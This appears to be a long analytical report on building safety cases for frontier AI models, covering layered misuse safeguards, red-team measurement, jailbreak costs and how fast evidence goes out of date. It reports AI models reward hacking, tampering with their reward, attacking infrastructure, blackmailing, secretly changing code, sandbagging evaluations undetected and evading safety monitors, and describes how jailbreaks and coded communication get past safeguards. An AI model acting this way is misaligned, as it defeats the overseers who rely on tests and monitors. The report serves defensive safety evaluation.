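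A second experiment separates willingness from skill more cleanly. Anthropic trained a version of Claude Opus 4.8 on 80 flawed tasks that rewarded cheating, then tested it alongside eight of its production models in a simplified copy of the Hugging Face incident. The technical steps were easy enough that only willingness mattered. The model trained to cheat carried out the attack in 38% of runs, and the production models never did.

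In simulations, the same model also tampered with its own reward, gave advice on building biological weapons to satisfy a grader, and repeatedly tried to get round safety monitoring. One fault in training therefore made the model worse at refusing misuse and led it to work against the safeguards. Rewarding cheating looks like a common cause of failure that can act without any rise in capability.

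The pace of development connects the two causes. Anthropic says that by spring 2026 it was producing training environments faster than it could check them. It froze changes for about a month and flagged more than 10% of the environments as faulty. In some runs, it had also accidentally trained on models' written reasoning, which could weaken every monitor and audit that relies on that reasoning. A company racing to improve its models may therefore weaken several legs even if the models' added capability alone would not.

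### What would show that the legs fail together

The most direct evidence would come from testing successive models on hacking skill, test recognition and the ability to hide a forbidden task from a monitor. If all three scores rise together, capability is probably a common cause. If hacking skill keeps rising while the ability to hide stays low, a developer can rely on monitoring for now. The hiding test needs to reward the model for succeeding, because without that incentive the test will underestimate the model's ability to hide.

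To test whether safeguards and propensity fail together, a developer could take harmful actions that a model has rationalized and compare how often a monitor misses them with and without the model's justification. Anthropic made this comparison for Mythos 5 and found strong dependence for one monitor. Equal miss rates across many incidents would be good evidence that a monitor does not share the model's errors.

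Developers could also count the occasions on which a model could have caused harm and did not. Anthropic's seven runs are alarming, but calculating a failure rate would also require the number of runs in which a model found an open connection and left it alone. Investigators of any new incident could collect that number along with the facts METR wants established. According to The Decoder, those facts include which safeguards were active, whether the agent tried to deceive people, and whether it would have gone further in other circumstances.

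Real incidents can't settle whether all three legs can fail unnoticed. To test this, a developer would have to train a model to sandbag, evade monitors and behave well in audits, then see whether a team unaware of that training concluded that the model was safe.

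## Should stacked misuse safeguards be tested whole or layer by layer?

When OpenAI and Anthropic ran cyber tests with their filters off, they learned what the remaining protections could do. A criminal who buys access to Larch's model would face the filters and the other protections together. Larch can measure how well they stop misuse either by attacking the whole stack at once or by testing each layer and combining the results.

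### What is in the stack

Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, describe a typical stack for an AI assistant that runs on the developer's servers. (Joshua Clymer also led the 2024 report that rated arguments for safety cases.)

| Layer | What it does |
|---|---|
| Trained refusals | The model declines requests that could help to cause large-scale harm |
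| Input classifier | Blocks and logs harmful requests before they reach the model |
| Output classifier | Checks the request and the answer together, and blocks and logs harmful answers |
| Identity checks | Make it hard for a banned customer to open a new account |
| Account monitoring and bans | The developer suspends, warns and then bans customers who keep making suspicious requests, and reports the worst cases to the authorities |
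| Bounties and patching | The developer pays people who report jailbreaks, and updates the model and classifiers against them every 24 hours |

OpenAI uses a similar stack for GPT-6 Astra, the first model it has rated "Critical" for cybersecurity. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) lists trained refusals, classifiers, and later detection and disruption of abusers.

Trained refusals are a safeguard that depends on the model's disposition, so they belong to both the safeguards and the disposition parts of the safety case. If Larch includes refusals when it calculates how many attacks its safeguards miss, and then cites them again as evidence of good disposition, it counts the same evidence twice. A fault in training can also weaken refusals without affecting the classifiers, as when rewarding cheating made a version of Claude more likely to give advice on biological weapons.

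Some layers depend on each other by design. OpenAI has trained Astra to refuse a broader range of cyber requests from accounts it considers higher risk. If account monitoring underestimates the risk a criminal poses, Astra will refuse too little, so one mistake weakens two layers. Theft of the model's weights would be worse, because a thief could escape the whole stack. People who hold a model's weights can cheaply remove its trained refusals and disable its monitors, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*.

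### Why each layer needs its own set of attacks

Suppose Larch collects 10,000 attacks and tries all of them on each of three layers separately. Each layer misses 10%. If the layers fail independently, only 0.1% of the attacks, or ten, would get past all three. But when Larch runs the same attacks through the stack, this happens:

| Layer | Misses when tested alone | Attacks that reach it | Attacks it misses |
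|---|---|---|---|
| Trained refusals | 10% | 10,000 | 1,000 (10%) |
| Classifiers | 10% | 1,000 | 400 (40%) |
| Account monitoring | 10% | 400 | 240 (60%) |

The stack misses 2.4% of the attacks, 24 times the estimate, although all three separate results were accurate. The classifiers missed 1,000 attacks. Of these, 600 were among the 9,000 that the model would have refused anyway, a miss rate of about 7%. The other 400 were among the 1,000 that had got past the refusals, a miss rate of 40%. An attack strange enough to get past one layer is often strange enough to get past the next. Larch therefore has to measure each layer on the attacks that got past the layers before it. The product is then 0.1 × 0.4 × 0.6 = 2.4%. The order of the layers doesn't change this total, because a successful attack has to get past all of them.

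One reason a later layer might do badly on these attacks, according to AISI, is that an attacker and a capable model might communicate in a language or code that a weaker monitoring model does not understand. Upgrading the model without upgrading the monitor would make this easier.

It is hard to test a layer only on the attacks that got past the previous one. If Larch's refusals stop 99.9% of attacks, only ten of its 10,000 attacks are left to test the classifiers. The 40% figure also comes from a fixed list of attacks, most written without the classifiers in mind. A criminal who needs to beat both layers will revise an attack until it gets past them, which could push the figure higher. But the disguise that gets a request past the classifiers might garble it so badly that the model's answer is useless.

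OpenAI's published test results depend heavily on the choice of attacks. On its cyber jailbreak tests, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. For the fixed set of prompts, OpenAI told other models to write attacks that would beat earlier GPT models, so it expected those earlier models to score badly. Half of the prompts came from an attacking model that OpenAI had kept out of Astra's training, which makes it less likely that Astra had merely learned to recognise one attacker's style. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) cautions that its jailbreak tests target the model directly, without the classifiers, and so measure only one layer.

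If 8.5% of attacks get past Astra's refusals and the classifiers stop 90% of those, 0.85% of all attacks get through. If the classifiers stop only half, 4.25% get through. Testing refusals alone can't distinguish these cases. In a case study AISI published in November 2026, the way testers selected attacks made a monitor's results misleading.

### From red-team effort to risk

Clymer and colleagues mostly test the stack as a whole, but they measure the effort an attacker needs to get past it instead of a miss rate. They follow five steps from the UK AI Security Institute's 2025 *Principles for evaluating misuse safeguards of frontier AI systems*. The developer states what the safeguards must achieve and against whom, describes the safeguards, tests them before release, keeps testing them afterwards, and argues that the evidence is sufficient.

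The safety case cannot rely on inability, because tests show that the assistant would help with a dangerous task if it had no safeguards. Its top claim is that, with safeguards, the assistant adds no more than a threshold amount of expected harm. The adversary is a novice with less than $30,000 who spends more than two weeks on the attempt.

Threat experts write a set of harmful requests that a criminal would need answered, and a red team tries to obtain the answers. The testers can rephrase or split the requests, start with the easiest, use other AI models, and buy jailbreaks where a criminal could. The developer scores each answer from 0 to 1, where 1 means it is as helpful as an answer from the model without safeguards. This produces a curve for each tester, relating hours spent to requests fulfilled.

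The developer tests account bans separately, because testers who kept losing their accounts would spend less time looking for jailbreaks, and the results would be more erratic. In the main test, the developer tells testers when it would have banned them and adds the time needed to replace the account to their scores. A second red team measures that time by trying to get new accounts past the identity checks. For example, if a tester spends 40 hours on jailbreaks and would have lost three accounts, each of which takes ten hours to replace, the total is 70 hours. Adding the times this way assumes that looking for jailbreaks and replacing accounts are separate jobs, but it doesn't require the layers' miss rates to be independent.

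The test also needs to adjust for patching. A novice might benefit from only a few answers a day, because other work takes up the rest of the day, and so might get little use out of a jailbreak before the developer fixes it. A tester with the same jailbreak could work through the whole list of requests in an afternoon. The developer therefore updates the safeguards during the test after every three successful requests or after 24 hours, whichever comes first.

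The next step converts hours into risk, using what Clymer and colleagues call an uplift model:

risk = attempts per year × harm per success × average chance of success

The risk is R = aD∫p(t)f(t)dt, where a is the number of attempts, D is the harm, p(t) is the chance of success after spending time t, and f(t) describes how long different attackers are willing to spend. The developer calculates this risk with the protected assistant and with no assistant, and the difference is the uplift. Safeguards affect only p(t). An attacker who needs r answers and can use Q a day takes r/Q days with an unprotected model. With safeguards, the same chance of success takes r/Q + E(r) days, where E(r) is the time spent on evasion.

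Suppose Larch expects one serious attempt a year. Half of attackers give up after one month, 40% after three months and 10% after twelve, so the average attempt lasts 2.9 months. Each month of work raises the chance of a major attack by 0.1 percentage points with the unprotected model and by 0.01 points without it.

| Situation | Chance of a major attack in a year | Added by Larch's model |
|---|---|---|
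| No model | 0.029% | None |
| Model without safeguards | 0.290% | 0.261% |
| Safeguards double the time needed | 0.145% | 0.116% |
| Safeguards quadruple the time needed | 0.073% | 0.044% |
| Attackers spend one month finding a reusable jailbreak | 0.190% | 0.161% |

If Larch accepts an added risk of at most 0.1%, it can release the model only if safeguards make the whole job take at least about 2.25 times as long, which keeps the total risk within 0.129%. If the job took ten times as long, the model would not help an attacker. The last row covers a universal jailbreak, which works on nearly any harmful request. Having to find one stops the attackers who give up after a month, but it takes only a twelfth of the most persistent attackers' time, and they then account for more than half of the risk. Bans and patching can force attackers to spend that time repeatedly.

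After release, many more people will look for jailbreaks, and some will share them. Clymer and colleagues therefore want red-teaming to continue for as long as the model is in use. If the estimated risk is on course to cross the threshold, the developer has one month to improve the safeguards or restrict access. To check that a month is short enough, they simulate a sudden universal jailbreak that makes all the safeguards useless. In their example, the risk takes three months to cross the threshold, because novices need time to complete their attempts.

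That margin depends on the threat being slow. An intruder who already has access to a company's network might need only one working attack from Larch's model, and could finish in a day. Clymer and colleagues leave such threats as an open question.

Their final safety case also relies on capability limits and model dispositions. They claim that the assistant can't add significant risk by any other route, which is an inability claim, and that the model behaves in tests as it does in use, which is partly a propensity claim. In 2025, they supported the second claim by noting that models did not seem able to fake good behaviour reliably enough to pass safety testing. That support is weaker now, because OpenAI reports that Astra, when pushed to evade monitoring, could underperform on evaluations without being detected. Their other reason, that even a misaligned model is unlikely to have goals it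 would serve by helping a novice criminal, has held up better.

Clymer and colleagues admit that theirs is a toy model with very uncertain inputs and some false assumptions, such as that an assistant affects risk only by saving time. They would compensate with cautious estimates, but too much caution would cause false alarms and burden developers unnecessarily.

### How long expert testers need

The best public figures on how much effort it takes to break safeguards come from AISI, which has found a universal jailbreak in every system it has tested. Its December 2025 report compares two leading systems released six months apart. An expert broke the first in ten minutes with a publicly known method, while the second took more than seven hours and a new jailbreak. Both tests concerned biological misuse, which developers guard against most heavily, and AISI found it much easier to get systems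 to comply with other kinds of request.

In data from a public attack competition, AISI found almost no correlation between a model's capability and its robustness to attack (R² = 0.097). The effort developers put into defences seemed to matter most.

AISI tested OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in April 2026. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that AISI took six hours to develop a jailbreak that worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied. OpenAI then updated its safeguards several times, but a configuration problem kept AISI from verifying the final version, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. Testing the stack whole has a practical disadvantage here, because changing any layer produces a new stack that nobody has tested.

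AISI expects that a novice would take far longer than an expert to develop an attack like the one that took seven expert hours. If the ratio were 20 to 1, a novice would need 140 hours, or about a month of full-time work. In Larch's example, that falls in the last row of the table, where the model adds too much risk. Larch's decision depends on this ratio, which is a guess. If it were 200 to 1, a novice would need most of a year, and few would persist that long.

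*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), by the research nonprofit FAR.AI, measures how much it costs to find a jailbreak. FAR.AI automatically combined known jailbreak techniques into a very large range of attacks and ran several hundred thousand prompts against four models. It counted a jailbreak as universal if it worked on more than three-quarters of the harmful requests in a domain. Finding a jailbreak that was universal in every domain cost $58 for xAI's Grok 4.5. FAR.AI found none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimated that finding one this way would cost more than $14,000.

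FAR.AI's results don't contradict AISI's record of breaking everything it tests, because FAR.AI's headline figures assume a low-effort attacker, while AISI's experts can invent new attacks. FAR.AI found that, for some models, expertise increased the number of universal jailbreaks about tenfold. Its limit of $14,000 is also less than half of what Clymer and colleagues' novice might have to spend.

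Competitors' weak safeguards also complicate Larch's calculation. FAR.AI could unlock Grok 4.5's help with cyberattacks for $24, so criminals can already get help from a model other than Larch's. That raises the risk in the "no model" row and reduces the uplift from Larch's model, which would make Larch's safety case look better without making anyone safer.

### What a test with no breaches shows

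If Larch's red team makes 300 independent attempts on the whole stack and all of them fail, Larch can say with 95% confidence only that the true success rate is below about 1%. At a 1% success rate, there would still be about a 5% chance of 300 failures in a row (0.99^300 is about 0.05). To show with the same confidence that the rate is below 0.1%, Larch would need about 3,000 attempts with no success.

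The attempts are rarely independent. If the 300 were variations on 20 ideas, the evidence might be closer to 20 attempts, which would be consistent with a success rate as high as 14%. Criminals can also keep trying, and at a 1% success rate, 100 independent attempts give a 63% chance of at least one success. OpenAI allows for this when it tests Astra's refusals against attackers that adapt over several messages. Astra passes only if it resists all n attempts in an attacker's budget.

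The testers may also be weaker than the real adversaries. This matters less for misuse by novices than for scheming, where the red team has to attack as well as the model could. Clymer and colleagues' testers only need to be better than novices, but the result then doesn't cover organised criminals or states. Testers also need a reason to try hard, so Clymer and colleagues would pay bonuses for success, drop testers who do much worse than the others, and hire nobody with shares in the company. Published research, including work AISI announced in February 2026, shows that attackers can get through the layered defences of even the best-defended systems.

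An end-to-end test also doesn't show which layer stopped the attempts. The output classifier might have blocked all 300 failed attempts, with the other layers contributing nothing. Larch would not notice the other layers' weakness until that classifier was off, as Anthropic's biological filters were for contractors' chats.

### What a combined programme would measure

The main measurement should be how much effort skilled, well-paid attackers need to beat the whole stack, because the risk estimate uses that figure. Larch would also need to test a few real novices on a harmless version of the task, to replace the guess about how much longer novices take than experts.

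Larch could then record what every layer would have done with every attack. OpenAI ran one of its tests of Astra's behaviour with the safeguards in observation-only mode, in which they monitor but don't block. By doing the same during red-teaming, Larch could measure how often the layers miss the same attacks, using a single set of attacks. Two layers need extra preparation. The output classifier has no harmful answer to check when the model refuses, so Larch would need a copy of the model without refusal training. Account monitoring looks for patterns across many requests, so the testers would have to behave like customers over several days.

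Observation-only tests don't show how attackers adapt to each layer, so Larch should also remove one layer at a time and have the red team start again. If the full stack takes 200 hours to beat and the stack without account monitoring takes 190, monitoring adds little. If the stack without classifiers takes ten hours, Larch is effectively relying on the classifiers alone, and should focus on protecting them or building a different second layer.

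Testing in stages can also measure success rates that are too low to find by attacking the whole stack. If each of three layers misses 10% of what reaches it, the stack's true miss rate is 0.1%, and a red team that made 900 attempts on the whole stack would have a 41% chance of seeing no successes. If Larch instead sent 300 attacks to each layer, using only attacks that had got past the earlier ones, it would see about 30 misses at each stage and could estimate the total at 0.1%, with a standard error of about 0.03 points. But it would be hard to find 300 attacks that had already beaten the first two layers. Clymer and colleagues face a similar shortage when they test patching, so they make variations of each successful jailbreak and give them to different testers, but variations on one idea are not independent.

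The test without trained refusals also measures what the safeguards can do when the model is no longer disposed to refuse. Larch needs that result if it wants to treat the safeguards and the model's propensities as separate legs.

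## How fast does each kind of evidence go out of date after deployment?

If a red team fails to break Larch's safeguards in March, the result shows how strong they were then. Larch may still cite that result in September, when attackers know more and customers run the model with better tools. Larch may also want the same safety case to cover a newer model.

Evidence can go out of date when the model stays the same but its surroundings change, or when the developer replaces the model and applies the old evidence to its successor. The first case is easier to miss because it involves no new release.

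Evidence that was wrong from the start is a separate problem from evidence that goes out of date. When Anthropic published its February risk report, its biological weapons filters were still not running on contractors' chats. According to rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic later revised its verdict on known types of chemical and biological weapons for the worse. A limit on the age of evidence would not have caught that mistake.

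### Inability evidence

People keep finding ways to get more out of a model whose weights never change. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, sorted these methods into five types: tools, better prompts, scaffolding (software that organises the model's work, also called a harness), choosing the best of several answers, and generating better training data. They compared the methods by estimating how much extra training compute would have produced the same improvement. Most methods matched more than a fivefold increase in training compute, and some matched more than a twentyfold increase. Fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% of the original training cost. The estimates come from published benchmark results, not new experiments.

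The low cost affects when a safety case should expire. Buhl and colleagues include one buffer for a year of better scaffolding and prompting, and another for further training that uses more than 10% of the original pre-training compute. Somebody could fine-tune the model several times without reaching 10%, so the first buffer, whose size depends on a forecast, has to cover most of the risk.

Elicitation can have a large effect on measured capability. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (2026) cites a result that Claude Sonnet 3.5 solved 33% of the tasks in a software engineering benchmark with light elicitation and 62.2% with heavy elicitation. If the danger threshold had been 50%, a developer that tested only with light elicitation would have wrongly concluded that the model was safely below it.

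Researchers disagree about how much improvement remains once a model has good tools. *Harness Engineering* (2026) hypothesizes that success rises steeply with the first few additions, such as the ability to run commands and edit files, and then levels off. It cites an experiment in which tools added 3.3 percentage points, middleware 2.2 and long-term memory 5.6, while changing only the system prompt lowered the score by 2.3 points. If the hypothesis is right, evidence that a model can't do something should go out of date more slowly when the original tests used a good harness.

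*AI4AI at Test-Time* (2026) gives a reason to expect further gains. It kept a small model (GPT-5.4-mini) fixed, had other models write harnesses for it, and tested it on questions about what characters in a story believe. On one platform, harnesses written by stronger models raised its accuracy by 31 percentage points, compared with 17 for harnesses it wrote itself. The most successful harnesses built the task's structure into the software, for example by tracking each character's beliefs or handing predictable steps to ordinary code.

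A competitor's release of a stronger model could weaken Larch's evidence, because customers could ask that model to write a better harness for Larch's. The effect should be small while Larch's model is near the frontier, because few models are stronger, and it should grow as stronger models are released. But story puzzles are very different from hacking, so the size of the gain may not carry over.

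Published results can already be out of date when they appear. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* cites an audit of 4,766 papers that evaluated language models, which found that the median paper's testing conditions were 10.85 points behind the frontier on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that combines many benchmarks. thezvi treats 1.5 points on Anthropic's version of the index as about a month's progress. At that rate, the gap would be about seven months.

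Developers also need tests that are hard enough to measure the remaining margin. Models already score near the top of Anthropic's best task-based tests of automated research, according to rud.is. For its February report, Anthropic relied partly on a survey of 16 staff that considered improvements in scaffolding over the next three months, according to METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*. The next full report came out in August, well after that period had ended.

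### Safeguard evidence

Evidence about safeguards goes out of date as attackers learn new ways around them. One person can find a jailbreak and publish it, and attackers can use newer models from other companies to search for weaknesses. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) acknowledges that the company cannot guarantee its protections will hold against attackers who keep adapting.

Patching can bring some of the evidence up to date. After Larch fixes a jailbreak, it can check that the jailbreak no longer works, but it also needs to test the changed stack again. Safeguards can also improve faster than attackers do, as AISI found when it compared two systems released six months apart.

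Larch could base its retesting schedule on how often people break its safeguards. If skilled attackers find a serious new jailbreak once every three months on average, at random times, there is a 63% chance (1 − e⁻¹) that somebody has found one three months after a clean test. Larch would have to retest about every ten days to keep that chance below 10%. A three-month rule is reasonable only if serious jailbreaks are much rarer, or if Larch detects and fixes them quickly.

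Anthropic wants its own red team to become better at finding jailbreaks than all the participants in its bug bounty programmes combined. If it succeeded, a failed internal attack would be fairly good evidence that outsiders would not find a jailbreak soon.

### Propensity evidence

Propensity evidence goes out of date when the model's use changes. Old audits may still describe Larch's model well after two years of the same kind of work, but they could be out of date the day Larch gives it long-running tasks and a memory that lasts between sessions.

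Testing models in new settings can reveal problems that older audits missed. A year after the first report on models blackmailing people in simulations, Lynch and colleagues described four more kinds of failure: secretly changing code, helping users commit fraud, mislabelling transcripts to influence later decisions, and coaching whistleblowers. The original blackmail tests would not have shown whether a model did these things, which could be new behaviours in newer models or behaviours that nobody had tested for.

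The evidence is mixed on whether changing the software around a fixed model (its scaffolding) changes how the model behaves. *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone* (2026) describes a test of three models, each on 15 medical, legal and technical prompts under four system prompts. This gives 60 transcripts per model, too few to detect rare misbehaviour. A much larger study, cited in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, covered six frontier models and 62,808 observations. It found that scaffolding had only small effects on safety scores when the test format stayed the same.

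The larger study suggests that propensity evidence remains valid after some software changes. But safety benchmarks differ from hours of unsupervised work with real tools. In OpenAI's tests after the Hugging Face incident, the same models could be far less likely to compromise infrastructure when run with ChatGPT's software and instructions. A developer that tested a model only in that setting and then moved it to a bare agent harness would have badly underestimated the risk.

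Further training is a larger change because it alters the model itself. For example, flawed training tasks taught a version of Opus 4.8 to cheat. Larch should treat a retrained model as a successor even if its name stays the same.

### Carrying evidence over to a successor

Developers try to avoid testing every new model from scratch. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* quotes the rule Google DeepMind used for Gemini 2.5 Pro. If a model stays below an early alert threshold, the company assumes that models it develops before the next regular test will not reach the danger threshold. This assumption holds if the gap between the two thresholds is larger than the progress made between tests.

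That gap now has to cover more progress. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports METR's estimate that Anthropic's benchmark scores have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a range of 1.5 to 2.8. A buffer that would have lasted six months at the earlier rate would now last a little over three.

Progress on a particular skill can also be uneven. According to thezvi, Mythos Preview scored 54.8% on Anthropic's test of how well models could substitute for its researchers, the later Mythos 5 scored 50.3%, and Model 2 then scored 62.8%. Someone who saw only the first two scores might have concluded that the buffer was not shrinking.

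The DeepMind reviewers' more basic objection is that some abilities that would invalidate the safety case, such as situational awareness, also make a model more useful, so the developer is actively trying to build them. They want a safety case to state what observed behaviour would show that it no longer holds. They also could not tell whether DeepMind's "AI model" included scaffolds, tools and long-term memory, which makes it hard to know which changes would count as replacing the model.

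A stated scope, like the one in Anthropic's 2025 pilot, is a sensible way to reuse propensity evidence if it limits how much more capable the successor can be and how much its training can differ. Larch can reuse its safeguard tests of identity checks and account bans, which barely depend on the model. It would have to repeat tests of refusals and output filters, because the new model may answer differently or help attackers more.

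### Safety cases that change with the evidence

A dynamic safety case is updated by the developer after release. It links claims to indicators, which are measurements that would change if a claim were becoming false, and sets triggers that start a review. Some updates can be automatic, such as replacing an old test score with a new one, but people still have to decide whether the argument holds with the new score.

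The idea comes from older work on systems that operate in changing conditions. *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators* (2024) describes how engineers of autonomous vehicles try to compare their assumptions about the world with data from real driving. The safety standard UL 4600 requires safety performance indicators so that developers systematically record possible violations of their safety claims. But researchers had not explicitly explained why monitoring these indicators keeps the safety case valid.

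Larch could use these indicators:

| Claim | Indicator | Trigger for review | Automatic update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-experts stay below the danger threshold | Score on practice break-ins with the best new harness | Half of the margin has gone | The remaining margin and its estimated end date |
| The safeguards take 200 hours to beat | Hours that paid testers spend per successful attack | One success in under 100 hours | The hours figure in the risk estimate |
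| Filters check every request | Share of traffic that passes through the filters | Anything below 100% | The safeguard leg becomes unsupported |
| Audits cover the model's work | Share of use that falls outside the audited task types | More than 1% | The propensity leg becomes unsupported |

The third indicator takes few resources to track, and something like it could have exposed the gap in Anthropic's filters within days instead of eleven months. The other indicators are less reliable. Paid testers may find fewer jailbreaks because they have lost interest, and an automatic classifier may fail to recognise a new kind of task.

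A trigger for reassessment also works only if somebody notices the event. Anthropic's cyber incidents went unnoticed for months, as Rep. Casar's office complained, and a rule to reassess after a serious incident would have had no effect during that time. Misbehaviour that a model deliberately hides would be even harder to catch this way, so a dynamic safety case still needs scheduled tests.

### How often developers look again

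Anthropic and OpenAI both combine regular reviews with triggers. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (May 2026), which explains how the company meets requirements in California and the EU, includes a decision every six months about the safety reports on its most capable models.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI, for models under EU rules |
|---|---|---|
| Regular schedule | Publishes a new risk report every three to six months | Decides every six months whether to update a model's report |
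| Age limit for evidence | The coverage date is at most 30 days before publication | None stated |
| Reasons to skip an update | None stated | Capabilities have not materially changed; a more capable model is less than a month away; or the model counts as similarly safe or safer under the EU code |
| Events that prompt an earlier analysis | Public release of a significantly more capable model, or a finding that an internal model poses significantly greater risks | Evidence that undermines the earlier judgement, such as further training, riskier uses or a serious incident |

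OpenAI's first exemption fits inability evidence better than safeguard evidence. A model's capabilities may stay the same for six months while attackers learn to defeat its filters. OpenAI could still update the report if it had reasonable grounds to think its earlier judgement no longer held, but it would first have to notice the problem. The framework also commits OpenAI to recording foreseeable conditions that would invalidate its justification, which is close to what the DeepMind reviewers asked for.

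Under Anthropic's schedule, the latest published evidence can be about seven months old when the next report appears. The August 2026 report covered the period up to 30 days before publication, compared with 69 days for Anthropic's 2025 pilot. thezvi commented that a month's delay would have seemed fine a year earlier but now seems like quite a while. At 1.9 times the earlier rate, six months brings as much progress as more than eleven months did before.

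Outside review adds to the delay. On 8 May, METR (2026) published its review of the February report's section on automated research. Its two reviews of sections of the August report appeared 97 and 113 days after the coverage date. By the time the second appeared, Anthropic had finished training two more internal models, Model 3 and Model 4. The DeepMind review took six people, each working roughly one day a week, about three months. Larch trusts a safeguard test for the same length of time. Faster reviews need earlier access to the evidence, or reviewers who work inside the company.

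Anthropic can publish more quickly when it chooses to. Its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), on Mythos Preview, came out on 7 April, between the two full reports. Three days later, Anthropic corrected it to say that a red team had tested one key part of the monitoring system, not all of it.

Under Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the 30-day period for analyzing an internal model starts only when Anthropic determines that the model poses significantly greater risks, so a slow determination delays the analysis. The threshold for "dramatic acceleration" of AI research is a doubling of the rate of progress that AI itself plausibly helped to cause. In thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR's Ajeya Cotra says this threshold already appears to have been crossed. Anthropic had not yet published its own analysis when METR's November review came out. The company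 can also change the policy at any time, and thezvi's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* describes it as more a plan of action than a set of commitments.

### A year of Larch's safety case

Suppose Larch releases a model with a fourfold capability margin, meaning it would have to perform like a model trained with four times as much compute to reach the danger threshold. Larch assumes that better tools and prompts halve this margin every six months, so after t months the margin is 4 × 2^(−t/6). After twelve months the margin is 1, and the model is at the threshold.

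Larch relies on its safeguard tests for three months and on its audits until the model gets a new kind of task, which happens after five months. The chart below shows how long each leg of the safety case lasts if Larch renews none of its evidence. A filled square means that the leg's evidence is still in date that month.

| Month after release | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 | 13 |
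|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inability | ■ | ■ | ■ | ■ | ■ | ■ | ■ | ■ | ■ | ■ | ■ | ■ | □ |
| Safeguard | ■ | ■ | ■ | □ | □ | □ | □ | □ | □ | □ | □ | □ | □ |
| Propensity | ■ | ■ | ■ | ■ | ■ | □ | □ | □ | □ | □ | □ | □ | □ |
| Legs standing | 3 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

How long a combined safety case lasts depends on which kinds of evidence it needs. Larch can truthfully tell its board that all three kinds support the release for only three months. If the board requires any two, the case lasts five months, and if inability alone is enough, it lasts twelve. When Larch's model was close to the danger threshold, Larch needed both inability and safeguards to stay within its risk limit. A case like that would expire after three months, when the safeguards evidence goes out of date, even if the inability evidence lasted longer.

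A review every six months would come too late, because by then Larch would have gone three months without current safeguard evidence and one month without current audits.

The inability row is probably the least certain. Improvements come in jumps, and Davidson and colleagues estimated that most of the methods they studied helped as much as a more than fivefold increase in compute. One new method of that size would remove the whole fourfold margin at once, unless Larch's tests had already used something similar. If the margin shrank 1.9 times as fast, it would last a little over six months.

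### Does it help that the legs age at different speeds?

It helps if Larch uses the time to renew them. When the safeguard tests expire, the other two legs are still in date, so Larch can retest without stopping sales. Suppose it retests the safeguards every three months, always with good results, and takes two months to complete new audits after the new task arrives. Three legs are in date in every month of the first year except the sixth and seventh, when two are. In the thirteenth month, Larch loses the inability leg and has two left.

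If Larch doesn't renew its evidence, the same difference in speed can hide a growing risk. If each leg has an independent 10% chance of being wrong, and Larch gives no credit to an expired leg, the chance that it has no protection rises from 0.1% with three legs to 1% with two and 10% with one, all in under six months. Throughout that time, Larch could report that its model remained below the danger threshold.

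If the legs have a 5% chance of failing together, as in the earlier evaluation awareness example, the figures are about 5.0%, 5.3% and 10%. The first expiry then barely matters, because the three legs never gave much redundancy.

Larch also chose the expiry rules, so the leg that lasts longest in the table may not have the best evidence. The inability leg lasts a year because Larch assumed a smooth decline and a correctly measured margin. If its testers had missed a twofold improvement at the start, the leg would last only six months.

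A single product change can make several kinds of evidence out of date at once. In the experiment that *Harness Engineering* cites, long-term memory raised performance more than any other component. Adding it would also give Larch's model kinds of work that no audit had covered, and could let the model remember across sessions which actions its monitors had blocked. If Larch added memory in the second month, it might have to renew all three kinds of evidence before the first scheduled retest.

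## Can the dependence between legs be estimated or bounded?

To calculate how much protection it loses as evidence expires, Larch had to assume a 5% chance that all its legs fail together. It could replace that guess by calculating the highest joint failure rate its other figures allow, or by estimating the rate from evidence about what the legs share.

### Bounds that need no knowledge of dependence

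Suppose Larch puts the chance of being wrong at 10% for the inability leg, 5% for the safeguard leg and 20% for the propensity leg. All three can't fail more often than the safeguard leg does, so the chance that they all fail is at most 5%. For n legs with failure chances p₁ to pₙ, the general rule is:

max(0, p₁ + … + pₙ − (n − 1)) ≤ chance that all legs fail ≤ min(p₁, …, pₙ)

Mathematicians call these the Fréchet bounds. The lower bound is zero unless the legs are very weak. Bloomfield and Rushby give an example with two legs that each deserve 49% confidence. The combined confidence is 74% if the legs are independent, but it could be anything from 49% to 98% if their dependence is unknown.

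Larch's risk could be anywhere from zero to 5%, and would be 0.1% if the legs were independent. If the board accepts a 5% risk, Larch does not need to know anything more. If the limit is 1%, Larch needs either a stronger leg or some evidence about dependence, because the second and third legs do not lower the upper bound.

Evidence about pairs of legs narrows the range for how often all the legs fail together. Suppose three legs each fail 10% of the time, and Larch has shown that each pair fails together 1% of the time, as independence predicts. All three can't fail together more often than any two of them do, so the upper bound drops from 10% to 1%. The true figure could still be ten times the 0.1% that independence of all three would give.

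The bounds depend on the accuracy of the failure rates used to calculate them. If Larch measured each leg under conditions that left out the main danger, the true joint rate could be higher than the calculated maximum.

### A model with one common cause

The danger that Larch's tests leave out might be hidden capability, meaning that the model can do more than it shows. Suppose there is a 10% chance that Larch's model has it. Each leg has a 50% chance of failing if it does and a 2% chance if it doesn't. In either case, the legs fail independently of each other.

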